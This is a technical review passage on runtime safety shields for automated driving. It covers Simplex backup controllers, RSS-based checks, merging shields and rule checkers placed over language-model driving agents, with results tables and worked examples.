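Hegde and Bouroche tested the shield on a simulated ramp with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several cars learn together. The crash counts are averages for 100 test episodes.

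| Traffic | Crashes (shield / no shield) | Average speed (shield / no shield) |
|---|---|---|
| Light, 2–6 cars | 0 / 6.3 | 28.36 / 27.70 m/s |
| Moderate, 4–8 cars | 0 / 5 | 26.54 / 27.32 m/s |

In light traffic the shielded cars were 2.4% faster, and in moderate traffic they were 2.9% slower. Hegde and Bouroche left out traffic with more than eight cars because it might not offer enough safe lane changes. The test therefore excludes the conditions in which caution would probably slow the cars most.

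The unshielded policy in this comparison comes from *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021), which included a different shield for ramps where automated cars mix with human drivers. Hegde and Bouroche tested the policy without that shield, so their results do not show which of the two shields is better.

In Chen and colleagues' method, the supervisor runs in a roadside station that observes the traffic and receives each automated car's proposed action. It checks the cars one at a time, taking those on the ramp before those on the main road and also giving priority to cars near the end of the ramp or close behind another car. For the first car, the station predicts the next few steps, using the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL for human drivers and assuming that the other automated cars repeat their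 last actions. If two paths conflict, it replaces the car's action with the one that leaves the largest minimum distance. The next car then has to plan around this decision.

This order gives the car with the least road left the first choice of gap, and automated cars on the main road have to adapt. Checking the cars in turn also saves computation, because six cars with five actions each require at most 30 tests, compared with 15,625 possible joint actions.

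In the hardest setting, with four to six automated cars and three to five human drivers, the results depended on how far ahead the supervisor looked:

| Look-ahead | Collision rate | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 16% | 21.71 m/s |
| 0.6 s | 14% | 22.52 m/s |
| 1.2 s | 3% | 22.56 m/s |
| 1.4 s | 0% | 22.58 m/s |
| 1.6 s | 0% | 22.73 m/s |
| 1.8 s | 0% | 23.01 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 3% | 22.52 m/s |
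| 2.4 s | 5% | 21.31 m/s |
| 2.8 s | 5% | 21.83 m/s |

A short look-ahead detects some conflicts too late for any safe action. A long one accumulates errors in the predicted human behaviour, so the supervisor rejects actions because of conflicts that would not have happened. Each rate comes from about 90 test runs, so the increase in the crash rate from 0 to 3% is only about three crashes. The pattern still suggests that looking further ahead can make a shield both slower and less safe.

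The two designs differ most in their assumptions about other drivers. Hegde and Bouroche's shield needs no central station and assumes the worst case for the next step, but it works only if every car is connected. Chen and colleagues allow human drivers, but they forecast with the same driver models that control the simulated traffic, apart from 5% random noise. These models do not account for the end of the ramp, and simulated human drivers sometimes got stuck there.

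### What pays for a shorter gap

The remedy closest to how people merge is to estimate which drivers will make room. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei et al., 2019) simulates drivers with a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. A driver yields if the merging car will reach the merge point in less than c times the time the driver needs to get there. With c = 0.5, a driver 4 seconds away yields only to a car that will arrive in less than 2 seconds.

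The ego vehicle cannot observe c, so it compares each driver's movement with what a fully cooperative and an uncooperative driver would have done. If the cooperative driver would brake 2 m/s² harder, each half-second reading that matches this braking multiplies the odds of cooperation by about 1.7 under the study's error model. An estimate that starts at 50% passes 95% after six such readings, or 3 seconds. The readings are informative only if the ego vehicle approaches fast enough to make a cooperative driver react.

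In 1,000 dense-traffic scenarios, a DQN with these estimates crashed in about 0.6%, compared with 2% for a DQN that received only positions and speeds. A planner that assumed nobody would yield was the slowest and timed out most often, yet it still crashed in far more than 1% of scenarios.

None of these policies had a shield, and Bouton and colleagues say that deployment would require an additional safety mechanism. A shield with λ = 0.9999 could not allow the car to merge on a 96% chance that the driver behind will yield, unless the car could still back out, but it could let the car move towards the line and wait for a response. Merging into the shorter gap then depends on the driver continuing to yield after the car has committed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) train against simulated drivers with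 several levels of strategic reasoning, which exposes the policy to a wider range of behaviour but does not remove this dependence.

Connected cars can follow more closely because they don't have to infer each other's movements. With Hegde and Bouroche's half-second headway, a merge at 25 m/s requires a gap of about 30 metres, including the length of the merging car. In the traffic of the first table, about 61% of gaps at 2,000 cars an hour would be long enough, compared with 1% under the 113-metre rule. Hegde and Bouroche's test assumes that every message arrives complete and without delay. If the car behind brakes as hard as the car ahead but half a second later, it uses up the whole 12.5-metre headway.

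*A Rule-Compliance Path Planner for Lane-Merge Scenarios Based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2024) has separate merging rules for cooperative and non-cooperative traffic, so that a car doesn't rely on cooperation where there is none. *Z-Merge* (2025) gives its learned policies roadside measurements from the ramp, the merging area and the road leading up to it. It reports better safety, more successful merging and shorter queues than an earlier method, but its policies also depend on the roadside equipment.

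Li and colleagues let the passenger choose between a conservative and an aggressive style. A set of rules converts this preference and the traffic density into a limit on the policy's expected cost during training. The shield's own thresholds stay the same. A looser limit would increase both speed and risk, and drivers on the main road would bear part of that risk without having chosen it.

In this simulator, a passenger who accepted more risk would have gained almost no efficiency. Li and colleagues tried limits from 0.001 to 0.1. The average cost was highly sensitive to the limit, while the reward, their measure of efficiency, hardly changed. Both were best at 0.01.

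A shield can also adjust its margin to the traffic. *SAINT-ACC* (2021), a learned cruise controller, varies its time-to-collision threshold. With merging traffic, it scored up to 8.7% higher on safety than a competing controller and was more efficient. Hasuo suggests making RSS more flexible, for example by taking turn signals into account or by counting a swerve as a proper response alongside braking. Allowing swerves shortens the required distance but depends on free space to swerve into.

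Any such adjustment relies on the car's observations so far to predict the next few seconds. In the first example, if the shield classifies the driver behind as attentive and reduces the assumed reaction time from 1 second to 0.5, the required distance behind falls from 78 metres to 58. If the driver then looks down at a phone, that distance is 20 metres too short.

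## Switching to a backup controller or checking every action

Most of the shields described so far judge one action and leave the next decision to the learned policy. In a Simplex architecture, a monitor disconnects the policy when it detects impending danger, and a simpler controller drives until the situation is safe again. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

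### When the monitor has to switch

The architecture works in a cycle:

1. The learned policy drives by default.
2. At regular intervals, the monitor tests whether the backup could still keep the car safe.
3. If the test fails, the monitor disconnects the policy and the backup drives.
4. When a separate return condition holds, the policy drives again.

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the original design left the policy disconnected until someone re-enabled it by hand.

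The test in step 2 has to account for future states, as the game-based shields of Alshiekh and colleagues do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller can follow the safety rules from then on.

Let R be the set of recoverable states and Δ the time until the monitor's next decision can take effect, which is the interval between checks plus any delay in computing and carrying out the switch. The policy might do anything in that time, so the monitor may leave it in control in state s only if

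$$\text{Reach}_{\Delta}(s) \subseteq R$$

where the left-hand side contains every state that the car and the traffic could reach within Δ, given the assumed limits on their movement. If the condition holds, the next check finds the car in a recoverable state. Either the condition holds again, or the backup takes over while it can still succeed. A monitor that waited until the car had left R would switch too late.

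Phan and colleagues list three ways to run this test. The monitor can simulate the proposed action for one step, compute the full set of reachable states, or shrink R by a margin equal to the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time step. The last option needs the least computation but switches to the backup controller earliest.

The delay in Δ can vary a lot when a neural network shares a computer with the monitor. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) therefore run the monitor and backup on an isolated part of the chip with predictable timing. The backup can take over if the network misses a deadline.

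### RSS as both trigger and backup

RSS provides a condition for the monitor to check and a response for the backup controller to carry out. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023), the monitor switches to the backup when the gap is about to fall below the RSS distance, and the backup brakes at b_min.

In the earlier example, with the ego vehicle at 30 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s, the RSS distance was 56 metres, or 99 with one check per second. The timing requirement explains the increase. Suppose the backup takes the full half-second response time to start braking. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the policy accelerates at 2 m/s², the spare distance shrinks by about 41 metres per second, 30 because the ego vehicle moves forward and 11 because its own stopping distance grows. A monitor that checks ten times a second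 needs only about 4 extra metres, so it must switch at 60 metres.

Eberhart and colleagues prove that such a design is safe without knowing how the main controller works. Each theorem is a contract guaranteeing that the car always keeps the safe distance to the vehicles ahead if it starts in a state that meets the RSS condition and traffic keeps to stated assumptions. They prove this for a one-way switch to the backup and for a Simplex architecture that can switch back.

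The same work also extends the basic design to two layers of backup, for a car that has to cross to the hard shoulder and stop at a chosen place. The first backup plans the whole manoeuvre, but its proof assumes that other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them brakes or accelerates, a second backup takes over, which stops trying to reach the shoulder and only keeps a safe distance. Control can later pass back to the first backup and then to the main controller.

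In simulations with a conventional research planner from Mazda as the main controller, there were no collisions, and the car reached its stopping place whenever the other cars held their speed. In one run, the first backup was accelerating to merge when a car ahead braked. The second backup braked too, then returned control, and the first completed the same merge. When the other car braked for longer, the first backup changed its plan and merged further back. The proof is stronger evidence than these simulations because the number of runs is not stated.

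For traffic that changes speed, however, the proof assumes that no car behind the ego vehicle comes closer than its own safe distance.

### The same cut-in under both designs

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when another car cuts in 40 metres ahead at 25 m/s. The gap is shorter than the RSS distance of 56 metres, so both designs intervene.

With a Simplex architecture, the backup controller brakes at 6 m/s². Ignoring delays, the gap is long enough again after about 0.6 seconds, when the ego vehicle has slowed to 26.6 m/s. If the return condition requires 10 metres more than the RSS distance, the backup controller brakes for 0.9 seconds, slowing the vehicle to 24.6 m/s. The policy cannot control the vehicle during that time, even if the next lane is free.

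A per-action shield forbids keeping speed or accelerating, but the policy still chooses among the remaining actions. Under the RSS test for lane changes, only slowing down would pass, because the gap in the current lane is already too short. A shield that checks planned paths might also allow a lane change.

| | Simplex architecture | Per-action shield |
|---|---|---|
| Control in the next second | Backup | Policy, within the permitted actions |
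| Return of control | When the return condition holds | At the next decision |
| Ride | One sustained manoeuvre, often harsher than necessary | Smaller corrections, possibly at every step |
| Experience during the danger | The consequences of the backup's driving | The consequences of permitted or substituted actions |
| What engineers must verify | The backup, its recoverable states and the timing of the switch | The test for every action, and a safe action in every state the car can reach |

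*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a weakness of each design. Filters that correct individual commands can make the controls chatter, while a Simplex architecture restricts the main controller more than necessary if engineers can verify its backup controller for only a small set of states.

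A per-action shield also needs a backup for states in which no action passes, so the difference in verification is smaller than the table suggests. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) counts how often a filter over already trained cruise-control policies needs its emergency action. One version of the filter used it in 1,224 of 90,000 steps (1.4%), across 140 of 180 runs. No acceleration met the constraints in 812 of those steps, and the optimiser failed in the other 412.

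Both designs also depend on accurate inputs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a filter that shares a corrupted camera stream or map with the planner can fail at the same time as the planner.

### Learning with a backup

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs during learning by training 880 agents on control tasks without road traffic (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*). Learning improved most when the system switched to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set, rather than making the smallest safe correction to each action. On-policy learning benefited more than off-policy learning, but agents trained with either design could become dependent on it.

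The results here also depend on what the training code records. In a pendulum task, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup's action and trained on the replacement. The resulting policies still proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When the code instead penalised the unsafe proposal and ended the run safely, the policies proposed none. This is consistent with the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, where training on penalised proposals also had an advantage, although ending the run early may account for part of the difference in the pendulum task.

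Neural Simplex uses this penalty to keep training the policy while the backup drives. It simulates the policy's proposed actions and trains the policy on the results. Phan and colleagues tested it on a simulated rover crossing a field of fixed obstacles. The backup stops the rover, turns it to a safe heading and moves off. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, for an average of about 16 seconds.

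They then tested the policy alone from 1,000 starting positions. It would have triggered the switch in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. The share of runs that reached the target rose from 86.5% to 97.0%. Continuing the original training for 3 million more steps helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates came from situations the policy handled badly. But the obstacles never moved, so the test gives little evidence about driving in traffic.

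*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) also fine-tunes a learned controller from its backup's interventions. It adds imitation learning to limit the loss of performance.

### A safeguard that takes the policy into account

A safeguard with a fixed distance threshold intervenes at the same distance whether the driving policy is careful or reckless. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a safeguard that instead estimates what the current policy would do next and intervenes only if another choice looks clearly safer.

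Every 0.75 seconds, the safeguard simulates up to nine seconds of traffic 1,200 times. It tries the driving policy first, then explores braking, coasting, accelerating and, in some tests, steering. Each step without a collision earns 5 points, discounted by 0.95 per step. The safeguard takes over if

$$Q(s,a) - Q_{\pi}(s,a_{\pi}) > 1$$

where the first term is the value of the best alternative and the second is the value of continuing with the driving policy π. Nine seconds without a collision are worth about 46 points, so the threshold corresponds to roughly a 2% chance of an immediate crash that another action would avoid. As a further limit on interventions, the gap ahead must also be shorter than the RSS distance.

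The safeguard chooses again at every step, so it returns control as quickly as a per-action shield. Its simulations also use each nearby driver's past movements to estimate how aggressively that driver behaves.

Cao and colleagues compared it with an RSS rule that brakes and with a worst-case safeguard that can also change lanes. Each row of the table covers 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds in deliberately aggressive traffic. The last column rescales the crash counts to ordinary traffic by giving less weight to situations that are rare on real roads.

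| Driving policy | Safeguard | Collision rate | Interventions per 1,000 km | Estimated collisions per million km in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | RSS, braking only | 0.41% | 92.6 | 8.0 |
| Car-following | Adaptive, braking only | 0.36% | 58.3 | 4.8 |
| Car-following | Worst-case, with lane changes | 0.44% | 96.3 | 4.1 |
| Car-following | Adaptive, with lane changes | 0.29% | 51.0 | 2.4 |
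| Human-like, changes lanes | Worst-case, with lane changes | 0.71% | 167.7 | 2.2 |
| Human-like, changes lanes | Adaptive, with lane changes | 0.52% | 80.5 | 1.4 |

The adaptive safeguard intervened 37 to 52% less often. When it could only brake, it had 54 crashes compared with 61, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage was larger when it could steer. Hard braking then fell from 95.5 to 3.9 times per 1,000 km for the car-following policy, because the safeguard changed lanes instead. Cao and colleagues also report about 5% higher speeds, but some of their driving times exceed 125 hours, the maximum for 15,000 such runs.

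The simulated drivers were aggressive enough to cut in suddenly and brake hard, and many of the remaining crashes probably followed such maneuvers. The study did not run either policy without a safeguard, so the number of crashes prevented is unknown. Both policies were hand-written formulas, and the safeguard's simulations used the same driver models as the test traffic.

### Tests on small cars and a direct comparison

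Musau and colleagues tested a Simplex architecture on one-tenth-scale racing cars, mostly in simulation. Twenty times a second, the monitor computes every position the car could reach in the next second and checks whether any of them overlaps an obstacle or the predicted path of another car. If one does, a backup controller steers towards open space at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops within half a metre of an obstacle.

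The table adds up their results for three main controllers over 12 combinations of speed, traffic and obstacles, with five one-minute runs of each.

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no Simplex | Runs with a collision, Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network using camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

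The neural network still crashed in a fifth of its runs. At the highest speed, the monitor classified fewer than 40% of the network's actions as safe, so the backup must have driven much of the time. In later experiments, a longer prediction horizon removed all collisions but significantly increased the use of the backup.

A more recent comparison measures needless interventions. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, examine three designs:

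- **Model predictive shielding** lets the main controller act for one more interval if the backup would still work afterwards, and otherwise switches to the backup.
- **Gatekeeper** also looks for a later moment at which the backup would work, and lets the main controller continue until then.
- **Backup CBF**, a control barrier function built from a backup, makes the smallest correction to each command that keeps the backup usable.

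They prove that gatekeeper lets the main controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does. In their highway test, the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s in a clear lane, with a moving vehicle in the next lane. The backup maneuver is to change to an empty lane beyond that vehicle. Over five trials, model predictive shielding intervened an average of 32.5% of the time and Backup CBF 39.2%, while gatekeeper never intervened.

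The first two methods changed lanes even though going straight was safe, because their safety test was whether the backup would work soon. Correcting each action caused slightly more intervention than switching, but the choice of switching rule made a much larger difference. However, gatekeeper can approve a stretch of driving during which the backup would fail if the car needed it immediately. If the other vehicle departs from its predicted path then, the car may have no verified safe maneuver.

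### Switching back and forth

In the cut-in example, the backup returns control when the car has 10 metres to spare. If the policy then accelerates at 2 m/s² to regain its old speed, it uses up those 10 metres in about a second, and the backup brakes again. Passengers would feel the car brake hard more than once every two seconds. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can also make a system unstable.

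The usual way to prevent rapid switching back and forth is to make the return condition stricter than the switching condition. At full speed, Phan and colleagues' rover switches to its backup if the next step would leave less than 0.41 metres to an obstacle, and switches back only with at least 0.81 metres of clearance. The difference prevents another switch for the next four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

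Another remedy is to keep the backup controller in control for a minimum time. *ReBound* (2026), a method for training fast driving on a real vehicle, returns control only after a set number of steps without a collision. Eberhart and colleagues prove that a manoeuvre must eventually end if a timer keeps the backup in control for a minimum period after each switch, and permanently after a final deadline. They prove the same for a counter that limits the number of switches.

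A margin or a timer doesn't account for what the policy will do next, so Phan and colleagues also propose simulating the policy for several steps and returning control to it only if it would not trigger another switch to the backup. In the cut-in example, the simulation would show the policy accelerating again, and the backup would keep driving.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) smooths the transition by applying a weighted average of both controllers' commands. This can improve comfort, but the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average command sends the car straight into it.

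### When the backup is the danger

A backup controller that brakes hard can cause a rear-end collision, as in the motorway ramp example. A collision occurs if the controller brakes from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² and a driver 20 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, brakes equally hard one second later. The proof by Eberhart and colleagues does not cover this case because the follower was already too close.

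Braking at 3 m/s² would avoid the collision if the car behind still braked at 6 m/s². But setting b_min to 3 m/s² raises the RSS distance to the car ahead from 56 metres to 136, so the monitor would have to switch to the backup much earlier. Verifying the backup only against the traffic ahead would not reveal this tradeoff.

Something similar may explain Musau and colleagues' worst result. With the gap-following controller at 0.5 m/s and two other cars, adding the Simplex architecture raised collisions from none of ten runs to all ten. The other cars also drove at 0.5 m/s, so they could have run into the car if the backup controller had slowed or stopped it. Musau and colleagues had not verified the backup controller, and they acknowledge that it is imperfect.

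A backup can also become unsafe when the road changes. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) tests a car travelling at 10 m/s towards one or two obstacles on black ice, where tyres have a quarter of their normal grip. The car has no information about the ice until it reaches it. Its main controller ignores obstacles, so avoiding them depends entirely on the safety filter. Over 100 trials, filters whose only backup was braking failed 62 to 78% of the time, and those whose only backup was a fixed lane change failed 14 to 82% of the time.

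Their own filter simulates four options at each step: braking, changing left, changing right and continuing. It had no failures and took about 6 milliseconds per step. An existing method with the same options also had no failures but took 494 milliseconds, during which the car travels 5 metres. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) handles changed conditions differently, using a single backup speed controller that relearns the vehicle's behaviour while driving.

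A filter with several backups can still fail if it chooses badly among them. When Kim and colleagues made their filter pick the option that changed the main controller's command least, it failed in 34% of trials. It had no failures when it picked the option that left the widest range of steering and acceleration commands available.

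## Rule checkers over language-model driving agents

Since 2023, researchers have also tested language models such as GPT-4 as the driving policy. Software gives the model camera images or a text description of the traffic, the model reasons about the scene and chooses a tactical action, and a controller carries it out. The model's general knowledge may help in situations that a policy trained in one simulator has never encountered, but nothing ensures that the action it chooses is safe.

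### Two early designs

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3.5 to control the ego vehicle in highway-env. For each decision, a program describes the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby cars in sentences. It then searches a memory of past scenes for the most similar ones and adds them to the prompt, along with the reasoning that worked there. The model reasons step by step and ends its answer with the number of one of five actions. After a crash, GPT-4 reviews the decisions and stores a corrected version in the memory.

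Without memories, DiLu's model completed no drives. With 40 memories, it avoided collisions in 70% of 30-second drives on a four-lane highway and in 35% of drives in denser traffic on five lanes, with ten scenarios for each setting. A reinforcement-learning policy trained for 600,000 episodes on the four-lane highway reached 69% on that highway, but its performance dropped by 85% in the denser traffic. DiLu coped better with unfamiliar traffic but still crashed in most of the dense drives, and no component outside the model checked its answers.

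Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, use a model predictive controller to check GPT-4's lane choices. GPT-4 names a target lane, and the controller searches for a path in that lane that stays clear of the other cars' predicted positions. If it finds one, the car follows it. If not, the software reports the failure to GPT-4 and asks for another decision. If no choice works, the car stays in its lane and brakes.

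In a lane-change test of 17 episodes, this agent had no collisions, while an earlier language-model driver with a simpler safety rule crashed in 47.1%. When Wang and colleagues removed the module that corrects and explains the model's mistakes, there were still no collisions, but the success rate fell from 100% to 92.3%. Without the fail-safe braking, the collision rate was 23.1%. These results suggest that the braking prevented more crashes than that module did, though the samples are tiny, since the two percentages fit 12 and 3 out of 13 runs. The braking rule ignores cars behind, on the assumption that the ego vehicle is usually the fastest car on the road.

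### What changes for the shield

A DQN gives every action a value, so a shield that rejects the best action can try the second best, but a language model usually names only one action. In SanDRA, Lin and colleagues therefore ask the model to rank its three best combinations of speed and lane choice, then test them in order until one passes. On 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions passed in 99.8% of cases on average. That check used the recorded movements of the other vehicles, which a car on the road would not have.

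A language model's answers also depend on the wording of its prompt. GPT-4o suggested safe actions most often when Lin and colleagues told it to drive cautiously, and less often when they told it to drive aggressively or gave no instruction. A trained DQN, by contrast, always gives the same values for the same observation. The description of the scene can also be wrong. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that models that use camera images may brake for objects that aren't there or fail to detect a pedestrian.

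Language-model agents can also be slow to respond. DiLu needed 5 to 10 seconds per decision, but the simulated car made one decision per simulated second, so the simulation had to pause for the model. A real car at 25 m/s would travel 125 to 250 metres in that time. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average and a small Qwen3 model on a desktop computer took 0.67 seconds. The safety check took 0.033 seconds.

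Lin and colleagues found that testing all 12 combinations took less time than the model's reply, so a shield could test every action while the model is still reasoning. In high-risk scenes, *RESPOND* (2025) first uses fixed rules to cut the list of actions to a safe subset, and a small language model then chooses from that subset. This action mask removes most of the need to reject the model's answers. If the scene exactly matches a verified memory, the software repeats the stored action without calling the model.

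### One refused lane change

A checker that works on finished answers has to parse them first. DiLu's prompt requires only an action number, and SanDRA's requires a fixed format. SanDRA then gives each term an exact meaning. "Accelerate" means that acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s² for the whole planning period, and "left lane" means that the car is in that lane by the end of the period and stays there. The checker tests this meaning against safe distances, predicted positions or traffic rules. It has to reject any answer it cannot parse.

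Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20 m/s. A car in the left lane is 50 metres behind the ego vehicle and travelling at 30 m/s. The model outputs "change left". RSS, with the parameters used earlier for a human driver, requires a gap of 120 metres to that car, so the checker rejects the lane change.

The lorry determines how much time is available. RSS requires a distance of at least 44 metres to the lorry, and the actual gap shrinks by 5 metres a second, so the ego vehicle must start responding within 3.2 seconds of the software recording the scene. The table assumes that the ego vehicle keeps its speed while it waits.

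| | Small local model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First answer checked | After 0.7 s, 56 m from the lorry | After 5.6 s, 32 m from the lorry |
| Second answer checked | After 1.4 s, 53 m from the lorry | After 11.2 s, 4 m from the lorry |

The checker can respond to the refusal in three ways:

- **Replace the action.** The shield tests "slower", which passes, and the car eases off at once. The model finds out about the change only if the software mentions it in the next prompt.
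- **Ask again.** The software tells the model that the car behind on the left is too close. The model may now choose to slow down, or it may repeat the lane change. The car behind has come 3.5 metres closer by the time the small model replies, so the checker has to test the new answer against fresh positions. The small model can give four answers before the deadline, and GPT-4o cannot give even one.
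- **Fall back to a planner.** A conventional planner follows the lorry at a safe distance and lets the faster car pass, which takes about ten seconds. The model can then propose the lane change again.

Asking the language model again can produce a better manoeuvre, but it is safe only if a backup is ready to take over at the deadline. GPT-4o's first answer would arrive after the deadline, so the backup would have to act before then.

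The handover also takes time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) measured it for a car that receives its driving decisions from a remote computer. After an RSS rule detected danger, switching to the car's own planner took 96 milliseconds on average, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 2.4 metres. Starting the local planner in advance, at a low update rate, made the switch significantly faster.

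### Collisions with and without a check

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu in highway-env, using GPT-4o. Each rate covers 30 runs. The SanDRA results in the table are for the version that uses set-based prediction without traffic rules in the checker. A higher density means shorter gaps between cars.

| Traffic | Runs without a collision (DiLu / SanDRA) | Mean distance in completed runs (DiLu / SanDRA) |
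|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, density 2 | 93.3% / 100% | 116.5 m / 113.6 m |
| Four lanes, density 3 | 53.3% / 100% | 94.8 m / 88.6 m |
| Five lanes, density 3 | 76.7% / 100% | 102.4 m / 86.4 m |

The check made the largest difference in the densest setting, where DiLu crashed in 14 of 30 runs. In one of these crashes, DiLu had not allowed for how the gap would shrink if the car ahead braked. The two agents use different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

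In the lightest traffic, SanDRA with the weaker constant-speed forecast crashed in three more runs than DiLu, so there is no sign that this version of the check prevented crashes there.

*Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the same agent with and without a check. DeepSeek V3.2 outputs a manoeuvre, such as slowing down, and the software usually lists gentle, normal and hard versions of it. A world model, a network trained to predict how traffic will move, forecasts one second of driving for each version. The software picks the version with the lowest penalty, which includes 100 points for coming within 3 metres of another road user. Fixed rules trigger immediate braking if a frontal collision is imminent and can also override the choice if every version looks dangerous.

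In 1,000 drives in CARLA with 30 other vehicles and 8 pedestrians, the car collided in four drives (0.4%) without the check and two (0.2%) with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other measures improved more clearly. With the check, the car reached its goal in 51.1% of drives instead of 30.2%, and it braked hard 25 times per route instead of 207. Part of this improvement may come from the low-level controller, which also received the check's measurements of the gap and time to collision and used them to adjust the car's following distance.

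Because the world model is learned, this check can be wrong in ways that a distance formula cannot. On test data, the model's forecasts were off by an average of 0.85 metres after one second. *SARAD* (2026) relies on learning even more heavily. It uses a fine-tuned language model to predict collisions and trigger preset safety responses, so the responses never start if the model misses a collision.

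### Rules the model can ignore

Engineers can also write safety rules into the prompt, which is much easier than building a checker. The prompt in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) tells the model to treat any time to collision below 2 seconds as dangerous and to speed up only when it is above 3 seconds. In the highway-env simulator, the success rate was 87% with Qwen3-14B and 91% with Gemma3-12B. In its faster highway task, the rates were 72% and 94%.

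Both models drove very slowly, often slowing down or doing nothing when they clearly had room to accelerate. The fastest combination of model and task also had the lowest success rate. So the prompt made the models cautious but not reliable, and it caused the loss of speed usually associated with a strict shield.

SanDRA directly compares putting rules only in the prompt with also putting them in the checker. In all its highway-env runs, the prompt contained the rules on safe distance, hard braking and speed. With set-based prediction, the car kept a safe distance for an average of 19.6 to 25.0 of the 30 time steps, depending on the traffic. Adding the rules to the checker raised the average to between 27.6 and 28.4.

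Storing corrections in memory improved DiLu's driving, but the model could still output actions that went against them, just as it can with instructions. A new scene may also resemble none of the scenes in memory.

Training on rules has a similar limit. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into logic and uses them as feedback while training a driving model. The share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. A checker would still have to catch violations like the remaining 2.4% on the road.

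A check can also stand outside the model and still let it break a rule. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAuto*, use a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight and looks for the most probable action. One formula forbids accelerating at a red light. Another favours whatever the language model proposed. If the model proposes accelerating and the only alternative is to stop, the odds are

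$$\frac{P(\text{stop})}{P(\text{accelerate})} = e^{\,w_{\text{rule}} - w_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose, for example, that the red-light rule has a weight of 3 and the model's proposal to accelerate has a weight of 2. Stopping is then 2.7 times as probable as accelerating, so SafeAuto rejects the proposal and prompts the model again with the safer action. If the weights were reversed, the car would accelerate. SafeAuto learns the weights from recorded and simulated scenes, and the red-light rule received one of the highest.

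On BDD-X, a set of recorded drives with 2,123 test cases, adding this check lowered the rate of rule violations from 5.90% to 4.50%. On DriveLM, with 685 test cases, the rate fell from 1.03% to 0.75%, or from about seven violations to five. These tests compare predicted actions with recordings, so they do not measure collision rates.

### When the words and the motion disagree

Vision-language-action models take camera images and produce both a stated decision and a path to drive. A checker that reads only the stated decision may be checking an action the car will not take. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) examined MindDrive, an existing model of this type, in CARLA. MindDrive's stated speed decision contradicted its planned path in 83.5% of frames. In one drive, it stated in five frames that it was keeping to a slow or moderate speed while its planned path accelerated. The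 car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of these frames.

When MindDrive's statement and path conflicted on recorded drives with an expert for comparison, the statement was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%. A checker that tested the statements would therefore block many good paths and miss dangerous ones.

Commit2Drive trains the model to plan a path that follows its statement, which reduced contradictions between the two to 1.8% of frames on a set of ten routes. The car's actual motion still differed from the statement in 52.4% of frames because the model keeps replanning. The checker therefore has to test the path itself and retest it whenever the plan changes.

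In this design, two fixed rules can also override the model's decision, one for red lights and one for a short time to collision. A rule took 5.4 milliseconds to decide, compared with 35.5 for the model, but image processing still brought the whole step to 217 milliseconds. On the ten routes, the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, fell from 53.1 without the rules to 51.6 with them, so there is no evidence yet that the rules improve the model's driving.

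### Turning traffic law into logic

A speed limit is easy to write as a formula because it compares one measurement with one number. Rules that depend on a driver's reasons are harder to formalize. German law forbids braking abruptly without reason, and Lin and colleagues define braking as justified when the car is carrying out its fail-safe manoeuvre. Under this definition, every hard stop by the shield complies with the rule, even if the shield responded to a danger that did not exist.

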